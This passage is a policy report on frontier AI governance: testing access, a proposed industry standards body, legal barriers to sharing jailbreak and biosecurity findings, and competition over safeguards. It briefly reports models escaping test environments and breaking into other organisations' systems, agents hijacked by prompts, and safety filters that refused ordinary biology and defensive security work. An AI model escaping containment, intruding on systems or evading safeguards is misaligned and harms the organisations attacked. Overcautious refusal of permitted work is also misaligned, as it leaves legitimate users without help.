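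On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its restriction. According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), neither the president's spokespeople nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters, so there is no official American explanation for the change. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

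Narayan credited a recent summit attended by King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives talked. The Telegraph wrote that he had lobbied for the reversal himself. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

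His caution also applies to the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced 12 days later. OpenAI and Anthropic will mostly be giving the lab permission to use American models. When the US restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had to cut off all its users because it could not quickly tell foreign users from Americans. If that happened during an outbreak, the lab could lose its best tools when it most needed them, even if it had credits left. Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that governments negotiate guaranteed access with each other instead of relying on contracts with companies. The Cabinet Office's announcement mentions no such guarantee for the lab.

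## The planned standards body of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The Forum's guidance is not binding, and the government institutes can test a model only if its developer agrees. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could go further by setting common safety standards for the most capable models. OpenAI has confirmed that the three companies are working on it, but almost every detail comes from unnamed people who spoke to one news outlet.

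### From an essay to a working group

The plan grew out of an essay that Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called on the United States to create a standards body that the industry would mostly pay for and the federal government would oversee. At first, labs would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the US. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

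Hassabis had spent months discussing the idea with the Trump administration, European officials and other labs, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), and he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the proposal, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a stronger regulator, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares to the Federal Aviation Administration because it would be a government agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release.

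Bloomberg reported in July that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the draft executive order then stalled because too few people in the administration supported it. A Chinese summary of the reporting, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed new oversight. The White House then reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more.

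On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Three days earlier, Hassabis had again drawn attention to his proposal when he endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Neither statement included the body's name, powers or launch date.

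The Information reported those details on 24 September in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its unnamed sources said that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A working group was considering possible leaders, including Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who had been President Biden's science adviser. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says that the companies had already approached both, but 李 writes that nobody had formally contacted some of the people on the list.

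As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the companies have launched the body, appointed anyone to run it or published any rules. Their target period for launching it has not ended, so this does not mean they have abandoned the plan. Hassabis, who stopped running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, still supports international standards, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

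The plan is separate from the voluntary accord that the three companies, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed at the White House in September. The accord deals with each company's internal controls and does not create a joint body. On 3 December the signatories promised to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and to hire an outside auditor by the end of December. These dates come from a White House statement quoted at length in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The planned Standards Authority would certify auditors, but the companies may hire theirs before it can do so.

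### What FINRA can do and the new body could not

Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees stockbrokers in the US. FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses people in the business, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes. Its members' fees pay for this work (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). A public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rule changes.

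The law gives FINRA its power over brokers by requiring almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel members, and expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. Hassabis wanted an AI standards body to move towards this kind of power in stages, but the reported plan includes little of it so far.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The reported plan |
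|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | FINRA, with SEC approval for most of them | The standards body, which would consult the labs on its first tests | The Standards Authority |
| Who sits on the board | More public representatives than industry ones | A majority of independent members | Not reported |
| Who pays | Members | Mostly the industry | Not reported |
| Who has to take part | Almost all firms that trade securities for the public | Nobody at first; later, developers of frontier models offered in the US | Undecided |
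| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None at first; later, exclusion from the US market | Not reported |
| Public overseer | The SEC | The federal government | None |

Without legal powers, the Standards Authority could criticise a lab or withdraw its approval, but it could not stop the lab from selling its model. The companies could give the body more power by contract, for instance by agreeing in advance to delay any model that failed a test. Nobody has reported such a contract. Labs could also have a real incentive to seek approval if customers such as banks and hospitals insisted on approved models.

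FINRA's critics say it is too lenient even with its legal powers. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply fully. Kahn also describes an analysis by SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities litigation firms. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as restricted, it labeled none, while SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG's clients may benefit from findings like this, but it is still striking that FINRA did not label any firms.

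Part of the problem is who pays for the standards body. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, which gave the agencies a reason to rate the bonds generously. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes that AI companies should pay for shared testing equipment but not for the work of deciding what "safe" means. The labs could do this without waiting for Congress, but someone else would have to pay the people who write the standards.

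### Writing standards or testing models

The Standards Authority would reportedly support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how labs should carry out their existing promises, and certify independent auditors. According to 李, the working group had not decided whether the body should also test models itself.

A body that only writes standards would depend on others to find out whether a lab has met them. For example, it could require a lab to have outsiders attack its safeguards before release, but it would see only the outsiders' report. A body with its own testers could attack the safeguards itself and use the same methods on every company's model.

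Some members of the working group want more testing than the US government's centre, CAISI, can provide. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Industry money could pay for many more testers, but the working group had not decided how the planned standards body and CAISI would divide the work.

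A private tester with early access to every leading model would also be an obvious target for spies. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that FINRA has never had this problem, because its examinations of brokers don't produce national security secrets. A test that shows how a model can break into a power company's network might have to be classified, in which case the body could not explain its decision to the public.

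#### Biology and cyber

The reports about the Standards Authority do not say which risks it would cover. All three companies already treat biological weapons and cyberattacks as severe risks, so the body would probably cover both. The only published scope is in Hassabis's essay, which the companies may not follow. He wanted tests for cyber ability, biological threats and other serious dangers, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. In his plan, federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests that affect national security.

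The body would update its tests regularly, perhaps every three months at first. Hassabis expected it to develop the first tests in consultation with the labs, which would mean that the companies helped write tests their own models had to pass. He expected the body to write its own tests later and keep them secret. Secrecy matters because a lab that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them, deliberately or not.

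A common standard for cyber risks could give every model the same simulated networks, tools and number of attempts, and set a minimum share of jailbreaks that safeguards must stop. Labs' results would then be comparable, which they often aren't now.

Biological risks would be much harder to test for. The Forum's members have not agreed how much help to a novice is "significant", and the Standards Authority would need an answer before it could set a pass mark. A 30-day review would also leave no time for a laboratory trial with novices, so testers would have to rely on written questions and expert judgement. The proposal allows "up to 30 days" for the review, so a lab that handed over its model a week before release would still be following it.

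### Would the rules protect the leading labs?

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez agrees that AI needs rules. He wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", according to The Straits Times. He also argued that these labs could preserve their lead by setting the rules for everyone else, Infocom reports.

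Gomez is a competitor, but the mechanism he describes is plausible. If an audit costs about the same for every company, it will take a much larger share of a smaller developer's budget than of OpenAI's. The leading labs could also write standards around methods they already use, so that rivals would have to pay to change theirs.

Gomez's later conduct supports his claim that he objects to who writes the rules, not to having rules. In November, Cohere joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security, whose signatories promised to develop and follow common technical standards. France, Canada and four other countries also signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, but Google and Meta did not.

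Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) shows that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, was talking about antitrust exemptions, not the Standards Authority, when he warned of "moat digging". But a body run by the three leading labs would raise the same suspicion that they wanted to keep competitors out.

Hassabis's essay gives the best answer from the labs' side. He would exempt models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities, and give open-source developers seats on the board. Any company could earn frontier status by building a model that met the benchmarks, and he expects that status to carry prestige.

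This answers much of the objection, but a start-up would lose its exemption as soon as it built a model good enough to compete with the leaders, and the body would decide when a model was that good. If the official tests gained prestige, exempt companies could also suffer because customers might see the lack of one as a warning sign. More important, there is no sign yet that the three companies have adopted these protections. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the body will shut open-source developers out of standard-setting. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, which would spare them the cost but might also leave them without a say in the first rules. Zuckerberg does not seem to want a say, since he rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should answer for its own products.

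### Are voluntary standards enough?

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body to oversee AI models with advanced cyber abilities. They argued that voluntary industry commitments are not enough. CNA reports that they want the body to set standards for containment (the measures that keep a model inside its test environment) and to keep a register of serious security incidents that would eventually be public. They also want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight.

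The letter followed several incidents in which models escaped from badly isolated test systems and broke into other organisations' computers. It therefore deals with only part of what the Standards Authority might cover, and biological misuse is not among its main demands. Where the letter and the labs' plan overlap, the scientists ask for more. The Authority would write rules for reporting incidents, but nobody has said whether the public would see the reports.

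Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He thinks the incidents were mainly engineering failures, not evidence of a threat to humanity's existence. Even if he is right, that is a weak argument against the scientists' proposal, because industries often use binding standards to prevent engineering failures.

People who have worked on the industry's own efforts also have doubts. David Robinson, a former leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the White House accord "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). His criticism applies at least as strongly to a body with no government role. Someone who had been involved in the Forum's work told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the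 problem.

The labs do not claim that voluntary standards are sufficient. Hassabis always meant his proposal to become mandatory, and Amodei wants a regulator that can block a release. According to Infocom, OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan US bill that would make labs submit new models to independent evaluators. A company risks little by supporting a law while Congress is moving slowly, but these positions make it harder for the labs to oppose binding rules later.

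A voluntary body could still be useful because it could try out tests that a law might later require. Bengio told Fortune in July that he understood the practical case for starting this way, but that the labs needed "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system and independent audits of whether they complied. Hassabis's essay describes both a voluntary and a mandatory stage, but it sets no deadline for moving to the mandatory one and does not specify who would decide whether the tests were good enough.

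## How dangerous information, legal exposure and secrecy limit sharing

A standards body and the Forum's warning channel can both work only with what the labs tell them. Even if Congress removed every antitrust risk, labs would still withhold some of what they know about biological and cyber misuse. Some of this information is dangerous in itself, and some is risky to disclose under laws unrelated to competition. Labs also keep secrets because sharing them would help a rival.

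### When the warning is itself dangerous

A good set of test questions on biological weapons concentrates on the steps where untrained people usually fail, so it is also a list of what an attacker needs to learn. With the answers included, it is close to a set of instructions. Describing exactly how a safeguard failed creates a similar problem, because the prompts that got past a filter are useful both to the engineer who has to repair it and to an attacker.

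Software flaws become less dangerous to discuss once people have installed the fix. A lab can also describe a jailbreak fairly safely after blocking it, provided it doesn't work on anyone else's model. But if a model has explained how to get past a hard step in a biological experiment, that explanation will be just as useful to an attacker in five years, whatever the AI lab has since done to the model.

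Every recipient is another possible source of leaks. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn that an outsider could intercept a report or a recipient could misuse it. Suppose, for illustration, that each company holding a file has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year. If six companies hold the file and their leaks are unrelated, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 11%. That risk might be acceptable for a warning that lets the five recipients fix a serious weakness, but not for a record of dangerous answers that none of them needs.

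The Frontier Model Forum reviews its cyber material before publication because of such risks. In its May 2026 brief, it also mentions "practical resources for addressing misuse risks" that its members' exchanges helped to develop, but it does not describe them. This caution prevents outsiders from checking the work. Without reading a test, they cannot tell whether its questions are hard enough or its answers are right.

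Labs also have commercial reasons for secrecy, and readers often cannot tell which reason applies. SpaceXAI's safety framework allows the company to redact its publications to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property. It says the company may give unredacted versions to vetted testers or government agencies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes the policy, gives the company a score of only 25% for sharing information with peers and governments, partly because the policy says what the company "may" do, not what it will do. A trade secret loses its legal protection once its owner lets it become public, so a lab's lawyers have reason to object to publishing even details that would not help an attacker.

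### How other laws discourage sharing

The Forum writes that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or competitive harm. In June 2026, Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on export controls and on when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies had volunteered to government agencies. He gave no example of either problem stopping a warning. Much of the argument that these laws deter labs from sharing comes from the labs' own representatives, although it is easy to see how the laws could deter them.

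US export rules cover some technical information as well as goods. Showing controlled information to a foreign national can count as an export even if both people are in the United States. Labs employ many foreign researchers, and Google DeepMind is based in London. A general statement that a model has become dangerous is very unlikely to be controlled, but detailed instructions for producing a dangerous agent might be. A useful warning often falls between the two, and a cautious lawyer will advise waiting. The rules generally exempt published information, but this is little help with material too dangerous to publish.

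Information that a lab gives to the government could also be made public, because anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The law exempts classified material, trade secrets and confidential business information, but the agency decides whether to apply the exemptions, and the requester can challenge that decision in court. An agency would have strong grounds for withholding a working jailbreak, so a lab has more reason to worry about less dangerous but more embarrassing material, such as an email in which its staff doubt their own safeguards.

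An email warning other labs about a danger could turn up in a lawsuit. If someone uses a model to cause harm, the victims may sue its developer, and a court may want to know what the developer knew. The email is evidence that the sender knew about the danger and that the recipients had heard of it, so both sides may prefer not to have the warning in writing. Kolt and colleagues also raise the possibility that a lab legally required to disclose its safety tests might test less thoroughly.

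The Forum worries that a private warning could trigger a duty to report. How justified this worry is depends on the reporting rules, and a major US rule is not yet in force. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require many companies to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House Review* (2026), the White House was still reviewing the final rule on 11 November.

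The rule would apply to 16 sectors, including information technology, and would probably take effect in early 2027, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). To be reportable, an incident would have to put an information system, or the information on it, in actual jeopardy. A jailbreak that a lab finds in its own tests would not qualify, but an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might. If a rival told a lab that thieves were selling the lab's customer data, the message could give the lab the "reasonable belief" that starts the 72-hour reporting period.

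Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the EU's AI Act has separate reporting requirements for developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A lab that sells its models in several countries therefore has to check more than one set of rules to determine what legal obligations a private warning might trigger.

### Knowledge that governments cannot pass on

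Governments classify some of what they know about weapons. An official who knows why a past weapons programme failed may see that a model's answer would have solved the problem. Most lab staff have no security clearance, so the official may only be able to tell them to block the subject. The lab then has to build a filter without knowing exactly what it is for, and it cannot explain the reason to another lab.

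Giving a few employees security clearances only partly helps, because they can discuss the danger with officials but not with uncleared colleagues who train the model. A lab that lacks the classified knowledge may also misjudge its own results. It may dismiss a dangerous answer as textbook material or spend months on one that experts consider useless.

### What the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects

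Congress has dealt with many of these legal problems for cyber threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other and with the government for cybersecurity purposes. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, they may do so "notwithstanding any other provision of law", as long as they protect classified information. Read literally, that phrase would also override export controls. Brown (2026), in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, calls the wording critical to companies' confidence that they could share without facing ruinous lawsuits.

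The Act's antitrust exemption gives companies firmer protection than the government's 2014 policy statement. Senders must remove personal details that they know are unrelated to the threat, and recipients must respect any lawful limits that senders place on the information. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act. The Act creates no duty to share a warning or act on one.

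Federal agencies must not release the information companies share with them to the public, and companies keep their trade secret protection. The U.S. Code also bars governments from using the information to regulate a company's lawful activities, with an exception for rules specifically about cyber threats. A company generally has to share information with the federal government through a process run by the Department of Homeland Security to be protected from lawsuits over it, so an informal email to a testing institute in another department might not be covered.

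As of early December 2026, the Act was due to expire on 11 December. It originally expired in September 2025. *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (Federal News Network, 2026) describes two brief lapses since then and names Senator Rand Paul, who has free speech concerns, as the main obstacle to a long renewal. Congress renewed the Act retroactively in February 2026, but that did little to help anyone who had to decide during a lapse whether to send a warning. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035.

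#### Does it cover a jailbreak?

An indicator can be a method of defeating a "security control". The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines this as a measure that protects an information system, or the information on it, from unauthorised efforts to affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A prompt that hijacks an AI agent and makes it hand over a user's private files has defeated such a control. If a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to grow a pathogen, the answer endangers people, but nobody has stolen any data and the computer is running normally.

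A lab could argue that a jailbreak is a cybersecurity threat because making a model break its rules affects the system's integrity. But the definition excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service, and some jailbreaks may do no more than that. The table applies the definitions to six kinds of information, though lawyers could reasonably disagree about the middle rows.

| What a lab might share | Is it likely to be covered? |
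|---|---|
| How intruders broke into the lab's servers | Yes |
| A prompt that makes an AI agent hand over private files | Yes |
| An account of data poisoning | Probably, if someone broke in to plant the data; less clear if they posted it on a public website |
| A jailbreak that gets a model to write an attack tool | Arguably, especially if someone has used the tool on a real system |
| A jailbreak that gets advice on a biological weapon | Probably not |
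| A test result showing that a model helps novices in biology | No |

Official guidance supports a narrow reading. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) says the Act covers information about AI only if it meets the ordinary definitions. CISA evidently expects companies to share some prompts, since the checklist in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) includes the adversarial prompts used in an attack and the model's responses. But the playbook excludes "AI safety topics", including risks to human life and health. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that existing antitrust protections do not necessarily cover even data poisoning, and that the Department of Homeland Security should create a protection that explicitly covers attacks on AI models.

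The Act lets agencies use the indicators they receive to prevent someone from using a weapon of mass destruction. That provision governs only what the government does with information the Act already covers, so it does not make a biological test result a cyber threat indicator.

Biology appears to have no equivalent law. The exemption Senators Banks and Schiff proposed would cover biological threats, but an antitrust exemption does not by itself prevent lawsuits over known dangers, public records requests or export violations. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the 2015 Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but the changes described in MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) concern cybersecurity and would not fill the gap in biology.

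### An invented example: an unreleased model crosses a biological threshold

In this hypothetical example, a lab is testing an unannounced model. The model reliably helps people with basic scientific training get past a step where they would normally give up, and the lab concludes that the model has crossed a biological threshold. The lab now has that conclusion, the test questions, the scores and a record of the dangerous answers. Its researchers also suspect that a new batch of training data caused the jump in ability.

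If the lab and a rival both belong to the Forum, the agreement lets the lab tell the rival that a model has crossed the threshold, describe the task in general terms and suggest a test for it. The rival would also learn that a strong new model is on the way. Naming the training data would make the warning more useful, because the rival could check its own data for the same material. But the rival could also look for that material to improve its next model. The agreement forbids this, but it would be hard to prevent.

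Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers show each other their risk test results and safeguards, while only governments see how the models were built. They admit that these categories overlap. In their biology examples, only governments receive the full list of biological training data, but other developers may learn which dangerous papers a lab left out. Our imaginary lab would have to decide whether it could share its suspicion with other developers or only with governments. It would almost certainly keep the dangerous answers to itself. Its lawyers would want to know whether any of the rival's engineers were foreign nationals and whether the message might appear in court.

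The lab could tell the US government's testing centre much more, including the questions and the scores, and could let the centre's staff try the model. Government specialists might spot a danger the lab had missed, though they might not be allowed to explain it. The lab would worry that someone could obtain its report through a records request, or that another agency could use it to justify delaying the release. The 2015 Act would largely remove both worries for a cyber threat indicator, but it would not cover this report. Giving the same material to the UK's institute could raise export questions, and the White House might object, as it did in September 2026.

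The lab could tell the public that the model had crossed the threshold and describe its safeguards in general terms. It would probably prefer to wait until release, because an earlier announcement would reveal its plans and alert thieves to a model worth stealing. Until then, its staff might use the model for months without the public knowing it existed. Victims of a later attack could quote the announcement in court, but concealing the result would look worse if it leaked. Outsiders would have to take the lab's word for the result and the safeguards.

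### Proposed remedies and their weaknesses

Official guidance would be the quickest way to reduce legal exposure. Companies that share information about cyber threats already have some, including an annex from CISA (2024) on sharing between private organisations. Lawyers writing on Mondaq point out that antitrust guidance governs only an agency's own enforcement decisions. Judges may find it persuasive, but private parties can still sue. Guidance would be more useful on export controls, because the government itself enforces them. It would do little about liability, since no agency can promise that victims won't sue.

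Labs could also share information through a trusted intermediary. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which ranks information sharing as its second most important priority, says lessons about AI failures are "learned in isolation and shared inconsistently, if at all". It considers, among other options, an information sharing and analysis centre, which other industries use to pool warnings. *AI Integrity* proposes a centre for AI that would include the leading developers, data centre operators and US security agencies. Its staff could remove the sender's name and any dangerous details and send each lab only what it needed.

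Removing a lab's name may not hide who sent the information. Kolt and colleagues note that the tests a lab has run can identify it, and there are so few frontier labs that the others could often guess. Like a shared testing body, the centre would also attract spies. The security agencies could help with classified threats, but their presence might deter a company that feared an investigation. A centre would need legal protection too. Industry groups quoted by Federal News Network say the Treasury Department's Gold Eagle initiative, which brings companies and agencies together to find and patch software flaws, depends on the 2015 Act.

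Labs could also share conclusions without the data behind them. Telling another lab that a model has crossed a threshold, or that a type of filter has failed, reveals little to an attacker and is less likely to break export rules. But the recipient can't check the claim, and labs define thresholds differently. A lab could exaggerate a danger to slow a rival down, or play one down to protect a release. An independent evaluator could examine the evidence and vouch for the conclusion, but that takes time, and the other labs would have to trust the evaluator.

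A new law could provide stronger protection. Felstead suggests modelling legislation on existing frameworks for information sharing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a conditional safe harbour, which could reduce a company's penalty or grant it immunity if it found a violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it promptly and corrected it. Some serious or bad-faith cases would not qualify, so a lab with an alarming result might doubt that the law would protect it. Without these exceptions, though, the law could shield a reckless company from claims by the people it had harmed.

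Legal protection makes sharing information less risky, but labs still need an incentive to do it. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers pay a deposit before joining a scheme and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith. Someone would have to judge whether a lab was withholding information, which is difficult when only the lab knows what it has found. The deposit would also have to be very large to matter to companies with billions of dollars in revenue.

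## How competition and absent developers limit joint safeguards

Even if every law allowed labs to share what they know, they would still compete for the same customers. Competition matters most for strict safeguards, because a filter that stops attackers usually blocks some honest users too. The lab that adopts the filter loses some of those users, while the lower risk benefits everyone, including rivals that did not adopt it.

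### A strict filter at two competing labs

In this hypothetical example, two labs of equal size are each deciding whether to add a strict biology filter, which would annoy customers who bring each lab $30 million in yearly profit. If only one lab adds the filter, it loses the full $30 million, because customers worth $25 million move to the other lab and customers worth $5 million stop using AI for this work. If both labs add it, customers gain nothing by switching, so each lab loses only the $5 million.

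Each filter also makes a disaster less likely. A disaster would hurt the whole industry, so each filter is worth $10 million a year to each lab, whichever lab adds it. The public would gain much more, but neither lab can be paid for that gain. The table shows how much better or worse off each lab would be per year than if neither had a filter.

| | Lab B adds the filter | Lab B does not |
|---|---|---|
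| Lab A adds the filter | Both gain $15 million | A loses $20 million, B gains $35 million |
| Lab A does not | A gains $35 million, B loses $20 million | No change |

Lab A is $20 million better off without the filter, whatever Lab B does. Lab B faces the same choice, so neither adds it, although both would be better off if both did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A lab would add the filter alone only if its own share of the benefit were greater than the profit it would put at risk. Here, that profit would have to be less than $10 million, or the benefit to the lab would have to be more than $30 million.

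The labs could promise each other to add the filter, but if nobody can check, each does best by promising and then quietly loosening it. Suppose instead that outside testers regularly send the same requests to both models, and that each lab will drop its filter if the other cheats. Over two years, a lab that keeps its promise gains $30 million. A lab that cheats from the start gains about $9 million if the testers catch it after three months, but $35 million if they take a year. The checks therefore have to be quick as well as accurate, especially since a company can change a filter at any time.

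A third developer that has promised nothing can make the agreement fail even if Labs A and B both keep their word. Annoyed customers can move to that developer, so each lab loses the full $30 million and gains at most $20 million from the lower risk, and probably less because attackers can move too. Perfect checks on the two labs would not prevent this.

### Why a warning costs less than a safeguard

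Telling a rival about a jailbreak takes some staff time, may be embarrassing and may reveal something about the sender's defences, but it doesn't drive away customers, as a strict safeguard might. The sender also benefits if the warning prevents a disaster that would have damaged the whole industry. Selfish labs could therefore be willing to exchange warnings but unwilling to accept a strict common safeguard. The Forum's members have signed an agreement on sharing warnings, but have only non-binding guidance on safeguards.

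But acting on a warning can be expensive. If the only reliable fix is a broader filter, the lab that received the warning faces the same choice as Lab A.

### What happened when labs blocked legitimate users

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a good test of the argument because the company adopted a very strict biology filter on its own. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology requests at launch because it believed the model could give a malicious user significant uplift. A less capable Claude model answered the blocked requests.

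Users complained almost at once. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported being switched to the weaker model in nearly every session. This happened even when he typed only "hello!", according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*.

Anthropic had expected the filter to frustrate biologists. It considered delaying the release until the filter was better, but then everyone would have waited weeks or months for the model. The filter probably hurt its business less than the one in the example would have, because most customers don't work in biology and those who do still got an answer from the weaker model. Still, Anthropic adopted the filter without any agreement obliging its rivals to do the same, so competition does not always prevent a lab from adopting a strict safeguard alone.

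In August, Anthropic retrained the filter using more detailed rules about what is harmless, and biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests. If the profit at stake in the invented example fell by the same proportion, from $30 million to $4.5 million, each lab would add the filter whatever its rival did. More accurate filters can therefore sometimes achieve what an agreement would.

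However, Anthropic did not say in its announcement how many harmful requests the new filter misses. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company made the filter more accurate without weakening it or gave up some protection to satisfy customers. Anthropic did keep blocking professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

Trusted access can also reduce the number of customers a developer loses by having strict safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November alongside Fable 5.2. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), the two are the same underlying model at the same price, but Mythos has fewer biology and cyber safeguards and is mainly for organisations that pass Anthropic's checks. A vaccine company that passes them has less reason to move to a rival, though a student or small laboratory that can't pass them still has reason to leave.

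#### Defenders who turned to a Chinese model

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team first tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards blocked the work, because the team had to submit real attack commands and the models could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

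This case is much like that of the third developer in the example. A legitimate customer ran into a strict safeguard and switched to a model whose maker was not part of the American labs' agreements. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Randolph Barr, head of security at Cequence, said he was struck by the asymmetry, since the attacking agent had no usage restrictions.

The case does not prove that the safeguards were a mistake. Hugging Face wrote that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models, and it also preferred a model on its own computers because this kept the attacker's data and stolen passwords in-house. Prior approval through a trusted access programme might have prevented the refusals, but a company under attack cannot wait for a lab to process an application.

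#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Competition has a stronger effect on precautions that cost more than a filter. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and under its new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor. A lab that is far ahead can pause for a while and keep most of its customers, but one with close rivals could lose them and leave the most capable models to companies that may be less careful.

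Anthropic made the original promise alone and weakened it when rivals were close, much as one would expect from the example. A pause might make nobody safer if it only lets a less careful rival take the lead, so Anthropic's reasoning is not purely selfish. However, no lab will pause if they all reason this way.

#### Evidence that labs accept some costs

OpenAI has also restricted products it could have sold more widely. In November 2026 it limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, after the model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In September it halted the release of another model over safety concerns. Sam Altman said the next day that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model", according to the Associated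 Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

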